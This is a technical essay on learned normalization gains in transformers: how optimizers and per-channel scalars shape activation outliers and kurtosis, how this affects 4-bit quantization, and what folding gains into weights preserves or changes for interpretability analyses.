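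Two pairs of runs differ only in the gains. Replacing the per-channel gains with a single gain reduced excess kurtosis from 1,575 to 67 without the projections and from 703 to 0.04 with them. Perplexity improved slightly in the first pair and by 1.1 in the second, so the models without per-channel gains did not avoid outliers by learning less.

Adding per-channel gains to a Muon model raises kurtosis, while adding projections lowers it, even though both can be folded into the weights. Foldability therefore doesn't predict whether a parameter will create or remove alignment.

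Park and colleagues then trained an Adam baseline and a Muon model with both changes on a trillion tokens. Kurtosis stayed low in the Muon model throughout training. At 4 bits, the Muon model averaged 35.7% over ten benchmarks, compared with 26.5% for the Adam model. In full precision, the Muon model was slightly worse, at 44.4% against 45.9%. Rotating the trained Adam model with QuaRot lowered its 4-bit perplexity from 14,476 to 16.6. Since this rotation leaves the model's function unchanged before rounding, most of the damage from quantization must have come from the orientation of the activations and not from what the model had learned.

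### Why both changes are needed

Rotation equivariance explains why only one of these combinations has a kurtosis near zero. When Muon trains the hidden matrices, two parts of training still depend on the residual stream's axes: the per-channel gains, and Adam's updates to the embedding and unembedding. Replacing the per-channel gains with a single gain removes the first dependence, and the projections remove the second, as a short derivation shows.

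Let $e$ be a token's embedding and $P$ the projection after it, so that the stream starts as $Pe$. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to this starting vector, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial P}=g\,e^\top,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial e}=P^\top g .$$

If we rotate the stream by $Q$, the projection becomes $QP$ and the stream's gradient becomes $Qg$. The embedding's gradient does not change, because $(QP)^\top Qg=P^\top g$, so Adam takes the same step on the embedding in both runs. The projection's gradient becomes $Qge^\top$, and Muon's step rotates with it. The two runs therefore remain rotated copies of each other, and the same argument works for the unembedding.

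With both changes, nothing in training depends on the stream's axes, provided that Muon trains the projections and the random starting weights are equally likely to have any orientation. The excess kurtosis should then be close to zero, and the measured value is 0.04. The derivation doesn't predict how large the kurtosis will be when only one of the two dependences remains.

The run with Muon on the embeddings keeps the per-channel gains but uses Adam on none of the matrices, and its excess kurtosis is still 361. Strong alignment can therefore occur with per-channel gains even without Adam on the matrices. Similarly, per-channel gains brought back high kurtosis in Kaul and colleagues' OrthoAdam experiments.

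Park and colleagues did not run the most direct test of this explanation, which would use Muon for all matrices with a single gain and no projections. By the symmetry argument, that model should also have an excess kurtosis near zero. They also did not train an Adam model with a single gain, which, going by the smaller studies, would probably still have strong outliers at 1.4 billion parameters. They cite He and colleagues as evidence that a normalization without gains prevents outliers, but He and colleagues found that it does not prevent them under AdamW.

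### Checking the Muon result

Park and colleagues may have trained the gains with Adam in some or all of these runs, although they write that they keep Adam "exclusively for the embedding layers". Gains are vectors, and Muon users normally train vectors with Adam, as Jordan recommends in *Muon optimizer*, the public implementation.

Muon could in principle train a gain vector rewritten as a matrix. If the matrix had one row, the update would be the gradient divided by its norm. If the matrix were diagonal, the update would be the sign of each gradient entry, as on Adam's first step. The choice affects how quickly the gains become unequal, but learned per-channel gains break the residual stream's rotation symmetry in all these cases.

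Park and colleagues report one kurtosis value per configuration, without repeated runs. McClendon and colleagues found that outlier channels vary considerably between random seeds. Three 410-million-parameter Pythia models trained with different seeds had no channel in common among their three largest. The number of extreme channels also ranged from one to three across the models they compared. They did not report how much kurtosis varies, but a single value is a rough measure.

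The gap between 1,819 with Adam and 1,575 with Muon could therefore be noise, or it could come from the learning rates, which were $5\times10^{-3}$ for Adam and $5\times10^{-4}$ for Muon. The 24-fold drop from removing the gains is much less likely to be noise, especially since kurtosis also fell sharply in the pair with projections.

**Other effects of the single gain.** SSNorm divides by the vector's length, whereas RMSNorm divides by its root mean square. In a stream of 2,048 channels, the length is $\sqrt{2048}\approx45$ times larger. If $\gamma$ starts at 45, SSNorm initially matches an RMSNorm whose gains are all 1, but an Adam step of a given size changes its output proportionally 45 times less. If $\gamma$ starts at 1, every block receives inputs 45 times smaller than with RMSNorm. Either difference affects all channels equally, so it can't favour particular axes, but it could affect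 how large the outliers become. A better control would keep RMSNorm and replace its gains with their average after every step.

Park and colleagues give a formula for kurtosis but do not say where in the network they applied it. Their histograms show the inputs to the attention and MLP matrices, after the gain is applied. If they measured kurtosis there too, unequal gains would affect it directly.

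A hand calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose the normalized activations are Gaussian, with no alignment, and one of 2,048 channels has a gain of 10 while the others have a gain of 1. Over many tokens, the excess kurtosis after the gain is about 13. The larger gain would have to be about 46 for the excess kurtosis to reach 1,575.

But gains can also shrink outliers. In one model, Qiu and colleagues found that the gain of the outlier channel fell as low as 0.004, while most other gains stayed near 1. After such a gain, a channel that had been 100 times as large as the rest would be only 0.4 times their size. McClendon and colleagues also found smaller gains on larger channels. If the same pattern holds in Park and colleagues' models, measuring after the gain would understate the outliers in models with per-channel gains, and removing the gains would have reduced alignment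 by more than the reported values suggest.

The measurement that gave 0.04 probably did not include the MLP's hidden units, because a LLaMA model's MLP multiplies two sets of hidden activations together, and even the product of two independent Gaussians has an excess kurtosis of 6. Measuring the released checkpoints before and after each gain would settle the remaining possibilities.

The models in the first two rows of the table have similar kurtosis, but rotating the MLP's hidden units lowers the 4-bit perplexity to 15.8 with Muon and only to about 30,000 with Adam. This rotation doesn't change the residual stream, so the rest of the Muon model must be much easier to quantize than the rest of the Adam model. Switching to Muon may therefore have changed the stream more than the kurtosis values suggest.

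After the same rotation, removing the gains no longer helps consistently. Removing them raises the 4-bit perplexity from 15.8 to 34.1 without the projections and lowers it from 22.3 to 13.5 with them. Much of the practical benefit of a single gain may therefore lie in the MLP's hidden units. Quantization error is only an indirect sign of alignment, but these figures are a reason not to rely on kurtosis alone.

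### Outliers that rescale the other channels

On Qiu and colleagues' account, outlier channels have a function in training, even if a model can train equally well without them. They raise the RMS, so normalization shrinks the other channels, and a small gain then removes most of the outlier itself.

Their bound on this effect becomes an exact formula in a simple case. Let one channel account for a fraction $r$ of the vector's length and have a gain of $\varepsilon$, and let all other gains be 1. The RMS after normalization is then

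$$\sqrt{1-r^2+\varepsilon^2r^2}.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.004$, the output RMS is 0.44 when $r=0.9$ and 0.14 when $r=0.99$, whereas with $\varepsilon=1$ it is always 1. A block can therefore receive a weaker signal for some tokens than for others, which RMSNorm would otherwise prevent.

This also suggests how gains could align outliers with single channels without Adam on the matrices. When an outlier lies on one channel, the model can suppress it after normalization by shrinking one gain. If the outlier were spread over many channels, the model would have to adjust thousands of weights across every matrix that reads the stream. Because the gains fold into those matrices, both solutions are available with or without them, but gradient descent may find the single-channel solution more easily when the gains are separate parameters. This is a hypothesis, since Qiu and colleagues did not use Muon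 in their experiments.

They tested whether the outliers matter by capping activations while training a model with 2 billion parameters. Without a cap, the largest activation was about 6,000 and the loss was 1.964. A cap of 1,000 raised the loss slightly, to 1.970, and a cap of 100 or lower made training diverge. A version with gates on its attention layers trained stably with a cap of 10, and its loss rose only from 1.957 to 1.960, which shows that much of the instability came from attention.

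Capping individual channels penalizes a vector's alignment with a channel as well as its size. A vector of length 6,000 that points in a random direction in 2,048 channels has a largest coordinate of about 480, so a cap of 1,000 would leave it unchanged. These experiments therefore show that the model uses its large activations, but not that it needs them to lie on single channels. For the same reason, the low kurtosis that Park and colleagues report doesn't contradict the rescaling account, since their model could still have large directions off the axes.

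Qiu and colleagues also replaced RMSNorm with Dynamic Tanh, a function that acts on each channel separately and so cannot use one channel to rescale the others. The largest activation fell to 73, but the loss rose to 2.216 even at the best learning rate they tried. They conclude that outlier-driven rescaling is essential for stable training and good performance. This is too strong as a general claim, because He and colleagues' OP models, which omit the normalization layers and stabilize training in other ways, matched the usual arrangement.

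The evidence is stronger that large activations serve a function another mechanism can take over. Adding a small learned gate after each normalization gave the 2-billion-parameter model with gated attention another way to rescale its channels. Its largest activation fell from 2,800 to 430, and its loss improved from 1.957 to 1.951.

### A scale before the normalization

Qiu and colleagues' other remedy adds a per-channel scalar instead of removing one. It is the learned vector before RMSNorm described earlier, which they call PreAffine. With $a$ for this vector,

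$$\mathrm{PreAffine}(x)=\gamma\odot\frac{a\odot x}{\mathrm{RMS}(a\odot x)} .$$

PreAffine shrank the outliers in the 2-billion-parameter model. It also lowered the largest activation from 1,960 to 988 in a 24.6-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. Activations still surged in the first tenth of training, then subsided. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the model relied on large activations until some entries of $a$ had grown enough to take over their role.

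The large values have therefore moved from the activations into the parameters. The entry of 7.19 mentioned earlier makes a stream value of 100 in that channel count as 719 in the RMS. The gain for the same channel is only 0.06, which then suppresses most of the enlarged value. The product of the two is 0.43, so the channel still contributes less to the next matrix than a channel with both factors at 1.

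Moving the outliers did not make the larger model easier to quantize. PreAffine raised its average benchmark score from 52.71% to 52.99% before quantization. After 4-bit rounding with a smoothing step, the model scored 50.23% with PreAffine and 51.23% without it. The version with gates after normalization scored 54.79% before rounding and 53.56% after.

PreAffine scales channels unequally before a normalization, so it can't be folded into the weights. Its lower activations therefore don't isolate an effect of training the way removing a foldable gain does. They still show that the position of a per-channel scalar matters. A scale before the normalization can replace outliers in the stream, while a gain after it can help the model use them.

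### Optimizer against gains

The evidence is uneven across optimizers. The matched comparisons under Adam only go up to 200 million parameters, and those under Muon come from one study of one model size. The TinyStories experiment that found no excess kurtosis with SGD compared optimizers, not gains. Park and colleagues' laboratory also released a checkpoint trained with Shampoo and a single gain, dmis-lab's *OSP-1.4B-100B-Shampoo-SSNorm*, but the study does not report its kurtosis.

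The table lists the results by optimizer. The second column gives the kurtosis measure, where "per-channel" means He and colleagues' version. Values are comparable only within a row, and the SOAP row combines two separate experiments. "Untested" means these studies report no run for that combination.

| Optimizer and study | Measure | Per-channel gains | Single gain or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, Elhage and colleagues | Plain | Far above 3 | As high or higher |
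| AdamW, He and colleagues | Per-channel | High | Highest |
| Adam, Park and colleagues | Excess | 1,818.56 | **Untested** |
| RMSProp, Kaul and colleagues | Plain | **Untested** | 70.5 |
| SGD with momentum, Kaul and colleagues | Plain | **Untested** | 5.0 |
| OrthoAdam with softmax-1, Kaul and colleagues | Plain | High | 3.0 |
| SOAP, He and colleagues | Per-channel | 5.1 | Much lower than with AdamW |
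| Muon with Adam on embeddings, Park and colleagues | Excess | 1,575.12 | 66.69 |
| The same with projections, Park and colleagues | Excess | 703.23 | 0.04 |
| Muon including embeddings, Park and colleagues | Excess | 361.35 | **Untested** |
| Shampoo, Park and colleagues | Excess | **Untested** | Trained, but no kurtosis reported |

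## What analysts keep and lose when they fold the scalars

Researchers who study or compress transformers often start by folding the gains into the weights, though folding after training cannot undo the gains' effect on those weights. Some measurements are the same before and after folding, but others depend on how training split the effective weights between scalars and matrices. We worked out the small numerical examples below by hand.

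### Why analysts and engineers fold the gains

TransformerLens, a library for inspecting language models, long folded normalization gains by default when it loaded a model. Version 3 added a loader that keeps the original weights unless the user asks for folding. The old loader still works, so two analyses of the same model can start from different weight matrices.

The library's notes, *further comments*, give a practical reason for folding. Analysts who want to know what a neuron takes from the stream are tempted to multiply the stream by $W_{\text{in}}$ directly, which ignores the normalization. Folding reduces the error to a constant and one factor per token. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, uses this to score the connections between all the components of a model from its weights alone. In the notation used here, the folded form is

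$$W_{\text{in}}\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x)=\frac{1}{\sigma(x)}\,W_{\text{in}}\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\Big(I-\tfrac1d\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top\Big)x+W_{\text{in}}\beta ,$$

where $\sigma(x)$ is the standard deviation of the channels. Only the factor $1/\sigma(x)$ still varies between tokens. It scales everything a block reads by the same amount, so it cannot change which earlier component has the strongest connection to that block. It does make the strength of a path through several blocks vary from token to token.

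Leaving out the gain can change a conclusion. Suppose a block writes $(1,1)$ to the stream, the final gain is $(4,1)$, and a token's row of the unembedding matrix is $(1,-1)$. The block seems to contribute nothing to that token's score if the gain is left out, but it actually contributes $4-1=3$ before the division by $\sigma$. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* therefore recommends folding for this kind of attribution. Keeping the gain as a separate factor would give the same answer, but folding makes the gain harder to forget.

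Folding also removes an arbitrary choice about how to split scale between the gains and the weights. Doubling one gain and halving the matching column of weights leaves the network's function unchanged but changes the cosine similarity between the weights of two neurons. To remove this kind of freedom, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) fold the gains before comparing neurons in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*.

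The compression methods SliceGPT, from Ashkboos and colleagues, and QuaRot must fold the gains before they can rotate the stream. Folding changes the reading matrix from $W_{\text{in}}$ to $W_{\text{in}}\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)$, and the rotation then changes it to $W_{\text{in}}\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)Q^\top$. QuaRot rotates with a randomized Hadamard matrix, whose entries all have the same absolute value. In a stream of 4,096 channels, this rotation turns a value of 100 on one channel into values of about ±1.6 on every channel.

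### What folding preserves and what it changes

The table compares folding LayerScale into an output matrix with folding a gain into a reading matrix. It applies when each block starts with normalization and the scalars are nonzero and unequal. An entry of "changes" means that the quantity generally changes.

| Quantity | LayerScale folded into $W_{\text{out}}$ | Gain folded into $W_{\text{in}}$ |
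|---|---|---|
| Network outputs | Same | Same |
| Residual stream | Same | Same |
| Vector the matrix receives | Same | Loses the factor $\gamma_j$ in channel $j$ |
| Vector the matrix produces | Gains the factor $\lambda_i$ in channel $i$ | Same |
| Row lengths | Row $i$ scales with $\lambda_i$ | Changes |
| Cosines between rows | Same, up to sign | Changes |
| Column lengths | Changes | Column $j$ scales with $\gamma_j$ |
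| Cosines between columns | Changes | Same, up to sign |
| Singular values and vectors | Changes | Changes |
| Rank and number of nonzero weights | Same | Same |

Each column of an MLP's $W_{\text{out}}$ is the direction in which one neuron writes to the stream, so folding LayerScale changes the angles between these directions. Each row of $W_{\text{in}}$ holds the weights one neuron uses to read the stream, and folding a gain changes the angles between these rows. Folding LayerScale also changes the values that software records at the output of $W_{\text{out}}$, although the block still adds the same vector to the stream.

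Along with folding, TransformerLens applies a step that does alter the stream. In models with LayerNorm, it centres every matrix that writes to the stream, which removes the stream's mean. The outputs stay the same because LayerNorm would subtract the mean anyway. The kurtosis of a single activation vector also stays the same, because its formula subtracts the mean. But vector lengths can change, and so can the per-channel kurtosis used by He and colleagues.

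With RMSNorm, this centring would change the network's function. The stream $(3,1)$ normalizes to $(1.34,0.45)$, while its centred version $(1,-1)$ normalizes to $(1,-1)$. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*, users should also turn off the centring of the reading weights for RMSNorm models. The same documentation describes centring the unembedding matrix, which shifts all the scores for a given position by the same amount. This changes the raw scores but not the probabilities.

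Folding a gain matters a lot for tools trained on the normalized vector. A sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct activations from a small number of active features, and a transcoder learns to predict an MLP's output from its input. In *Gemma Scope* (2024), Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues released both for Google's Gemma 2 models. They folded the gain into the MLP before training the transcoders, so anyone who uses these transcoders has to load the model with the gain folded in. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) did so in its evaluation.

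A transcoder is easy to convert for use with an unfolded model because its first operation is a matrix multiplication, and dividing column $j$ of that matrix by $\gamma_j$ gives the same predictions. An autoencoder for the normalized vector is less flexible because it is trained to minimize the squared error in reconstructing that vector. Suppose it makes an error of 0.1 in a normalized channel whose gain is 4. The error adds 0.01 to the loss if the training vector excludes the gain, and 0.16 if it includes the gain. Training on the two versions would therefore weight errors in the channels differently and could produce autoencoders with different features.

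Gemma 2 keeps some per-channel scalars even after folding because, as Lieberum and colleagues note, the gains of the normalizations at the end of each attention layer and MLP cannot be folded.

### Gamma migration

Apparent outliers can move with the gain. In an early quantization study, *Outlier Suppression*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2022) examined BERT, an older language model that normalizes the stream after each block. They found that LayerNorm's gains and outputs had their extreme values on the same channels. They moved the gain out of LayerNorm and into the next layer's weights, a step they called gamma migration. BERT's skip path also carries LayerNorm's output, so they had to keep a copy of the gain there.

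The outliers shrank without retraining. Wei and colleagues rounded the LayerNorm outputs to 6 bits and compared the results with the exact values. Across 12 layers, the cosine similarity was 93.3% to 98.6% with the gain included and 98.7% to 99.4% without it. The weights that absorbed the gain were barely harder to round, as their similarity fell from 99.95% to no less than 99.90%.

Migration by itself only partly solved the rounding problem. At 6 bits, it raised the accuracy of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, from 62.1% to 78.6% on the language-understanding task QNLI, still below the 92.7% the model scored at full precision. On CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement, the score stayed at zero. Since migration doesn't change the function in exact arithmetic, the QNLI improvement must come from smaller rounding errors.

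The gain can amplify outliers, as Wei and colleagues describe, or suppress them, as in the newer language models that Qiu and colleagues studied. Folding a very small gain makes the next layer's input look worse because it exposes an outlier that the gain had nearly removed. Analysts who report outliers at a layer's input therefore need to state whether the measurement includes the gain.

The same ambiguity affects a comparison in *QuaRot*, which shows outliers at an MLP's input in LLaMA-2 7B before processing and none afterward. The processing both folds the gain and rotates the stream, so the comparison cannot show how much each step contributed.

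### A two-channel example

Suppose the stream holds $(1,7)$ for one token. Its RMS is 5, so the normalized vector is $(0.2,1.4)$. Let the gain be $(4,1)$, and let two neurons read the result:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad V=W\,\mathrm{diag}(4,1)=\begin{pmatrix}4&1\\4&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Before folding, $W$ receives $(0.8,1.4)$ and produces $(2.2,-0.6)$. After folding, $V$ receives $(0.2,1.4)$ and produces the same two numbers.

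Now suppose training resumes with a learning rate of 0.01, and the loss has gradient 1 with respect to the first output and 0 with respect to the second. Adam's running averages start at zero, and its $\epsilon$ is negligible. The last four rows of the table show how much the effective matrix changes.

| | Separate gain | Folded |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | (2.2, −0.6) | (2.2, −0.6) |
| Vector the matrix receives | (0.8, 1.4) | (0.2, 1.4) |
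| Row lengths | 1.41 and 1.41 | 4.12 and 4.12 |
| Cosine between rows | 0 | 0.88 |
| Singular values | 1.41 and 1.41 | 5.66 and 1.41 |
| SGD, change in row 1 | (−0.034, −0.028) | (−0.002, −0.014) |
| SGD, change in row 2 | (−0.002, 0.014) | (0, 0) |
| Adam, change in row 1 | (−0.050, −0.020) | (−0.010, −0.010) |
| Adam, change in row 2 | (−0.010, 0.010) | (0, 0) |

The stored matrix $W$ stretches all directions equally, while $V$ stretches the first channel four times as much as the second. The second channel is 1.75 times as large as the first in the input to $W$ and 7 times as large in the input to $V$.

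The updates differ in direction as well as size. With a separate gain, the second row changes even though the second output has no gradient, because both rows share the gain. In the folded model, the second row does not change.

The folded cosine of 0.88 is the right one for judging whether two neurons read similar directions from the normalized stream. It doesn't show whether the neurons are active together, which also depends on the activations. Suppose the two channels of the normalized vector are uncorrelated with mean zero, and the first has a quarter of the second's standard deviation. The neurons' inputs are then uncorrelated, even though their folded weights point in nearly the same direction.

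### Causal experiments on the stream

Researchers often test what a model relies on by changing the residual stream at one layer and observing the output. Folding doesn't change the results of these experiments, because the original and folded networks give the same output for any stream vector, including vectors the network would never produce by itself.

Wang used folded weights to identify a two-dimensional subspace of the stream that seemed important for induction, the ability to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Deleting this subspace removed 82% to 96% of that ability in six models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Folding the gains could not have produced this effect, because it changes neither the stream nor what later layers compute from it.

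Folding changes the effect of adding a value to the normalized vector. In the two-channel example, adding 1 to the first channel of the matrix's input changes both outputs by 1 before folding and by 4 afterward. To reproduce the original experiment in the folded model, the analyst has to divide the added value by the channel's gain. Setting a channel to zero has the same effect in both versions if LayerNorm has no bias.

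The centring step for LayerNorm models can also change the result of an experiment on the stream itself. For example, centring the stream $(6,2,0,0)$ gives $(4,0,-2,-2)$. If we set the first channel of the original stream to zero, LayerNorm's mean subtraction gives $(-0.5,1.5,-0.5,-0.5)$. If we set the first channel of the centred stream to zero, it gives $(1,1,-1,-1)$. The results differ because setting a centred channel to zero is equivalent to setting the original channel to the average of all channels.

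In practice, folding is exact only up to rounding error. In a mixture-of-experts model, a tiny numerical difference can send a token to a different sub-network and then grow. For Mixtral, one such model, TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports output-score errors with a standard deviation of about 0.002 at half precision. It suggests skipping weight preprocessing for mixture-of-experts models.

### Whether the coordinates become arbitrary

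Even when a folded model has no per-channel operation left on the stream, its coordinates are not arbitrary. Folding makes it possible to rotate the stream without changing the outputs, but it does not perform a rotation, so the learned weights and activations keep whatever alignment they had with those coordinates.

In the two-channel example, the columns of $V$ have lengths 5.66 and 1.41. A 45-degree rotation would give both columns a length of 4.12, and the network would still compute the same function if we rotated the rest of it to match. Without that rotation, the two channels remain different. QuaRot likewise needs a rotation after folding because folding leaves the stream's outliers on their original channels.

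Elhage and colleagues trained a single-scale model without per-channel gains, and it still developed outlier channels. Folding the gains of an ordinary model into its weights produces the same kind of forward pass and gives no reason to expect lower kurtosis in the residual stream.

Sparse weights are another form of alignment that survives folding. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models trained to have few nonzero weights, which makes their computations easier to trace. The models use RMSNorm, so folding their gains doesn't change the number of nonzero weights. A rotation would replace most of the zeros with nonzero numbers. So would folding LayerNorm's mean subtraction, which turns the row $(1,0,0,0)$ into $(0.75,-0.25,-0.25,-0.25)$.

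### What a large folded weight means

Analysts cannot tell from a folded matrix alone whether a large entry comes from a large stored weight, a large scalar, or both. A column of fours could come from ones with a gain of 4 or from twos with a gain of 2. If the query, key and value matrices all have an unusually large column for the same channel, a shared gain is a likely explanation, but analysts need the original scalars to confirm it.

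A large weight also does not have to carry a large signal. Channel $j$ contributes

$$W_{ij}\,(\gamma_j n_j)=V_{ij}\,n_j$$

to output $i$, where $n$ is the normalized vector without the gain. This product is the same before and after folding. In the example, the first channel contributes 0.8 to the first output and the second contributes 1.4, although the folded weights are 4 and 1. Comparing these contributions over many tokens is safer than comparing weights, particularly since McClendon and colleagues found that larger channels tend to have smaller gains.

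Gurnee and colleagues looked for "universal" neurons, which respond to the same inputs in GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds. These neurons tended to have large weights, and the researchers inferred that the neurons were important, since weight decay would otherwise have shrunk those weights. But decay acts on the stored weights, and the researchers had folded in the gains as part of their standard preprocessing. With gains of $(4,1)$, stored reading weights of $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ incur the same weight decay penalty but have folded lengths of 4 and 1.

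This probably doesn't overturn their finding. They compared each neuron with others in the same layer, which share the same gains, and their measure also included the weights with which each neuron writes to the stream. A neuron could still have an advantage if it reads mostly from channels with large gains. Repeating the comparison with the stored weights would settle the matter. The search for universal neurons used correlations between hidden activations, which folding does not affect.

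The notes in *further comments* make a stronger claim, that "it never makes sense to think of W and w_ln as separate objects", where `w_ln` is the gain. This is reasonable for studying what a trained network computes, but too strong for studying how the network learned its weights, because the optimizer updated `W` and the gain separately and may have applied weight decay to only one of them.

### Working with folded models

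Anyone who might later ask where a large weight came from needs to save the scalars before folding, because the original weight and scalar can't be recovered from their product alone. According to TransformerLens's documentation, its folding function overwrites the weights, and users can recover the originals only by reloading the model. The saved scalars take up almost no space. GPT-2 small has 25 normalizations with 768 gains each, or 19,200 numbers, in a model with 124 million parameters.

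Folding changes some statistics, such as the cosine similarity between neurons or the kurtosis of a layer's input, so analysts should report these both before and after folding. Wei and colleagues did this for rounding error, which they measured for both activations and weights in each version. One value is enough for statistics that folding preserves, such as the kurtosis of the residual stream, provided that no other preprocessing step changes them.

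**Comparing with rotated activations** has the best published support of these practices. Elhage and colleagues did this for the residual stream, and Gurnee and colleagues used a similar baseline for MLP neurons, replacing each layer's neurons with random mixtures of them. For only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in one GPT-2 medium model, the correlation with the best-matching neuron in the other models exceeded the correlation with the best-matching mixture by more than 0.5 on average.

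Wang's baseline rotates either the component that writes or the component that reads, which tests whether the two line up with each other. Rotating the whole stream would leave Wang's connection scores unchanged, so these scores cannot reveal alignment with the channels. Testing for that alignment requires a measure that depends on the axes, such as kurtosis.

**Fine-tuning should start from the unfolded model.** This recommendation follows from the algebra, and the example shows that the folded and unfolded models take different next steps. Adam's saved averages also do not fit the folded matrix, because folding divides the gradient in column $j$ by $\gamma_j$. The closest published advice is a source code comment in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/layer_norm_pre.py* (2026), which reserves the gain-free normalization for "inference mode", meaning use without training,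 but gives no reason. None of the works discussed here compares fine-tuning from the two versions.

A folded model can still be trained. Ashkboos and colleagues fine-tune some of their compressed models to recover lost performance. They could not restore the old gains first, because the rotated and reduced stream no longer has the channels those gains multiplied.
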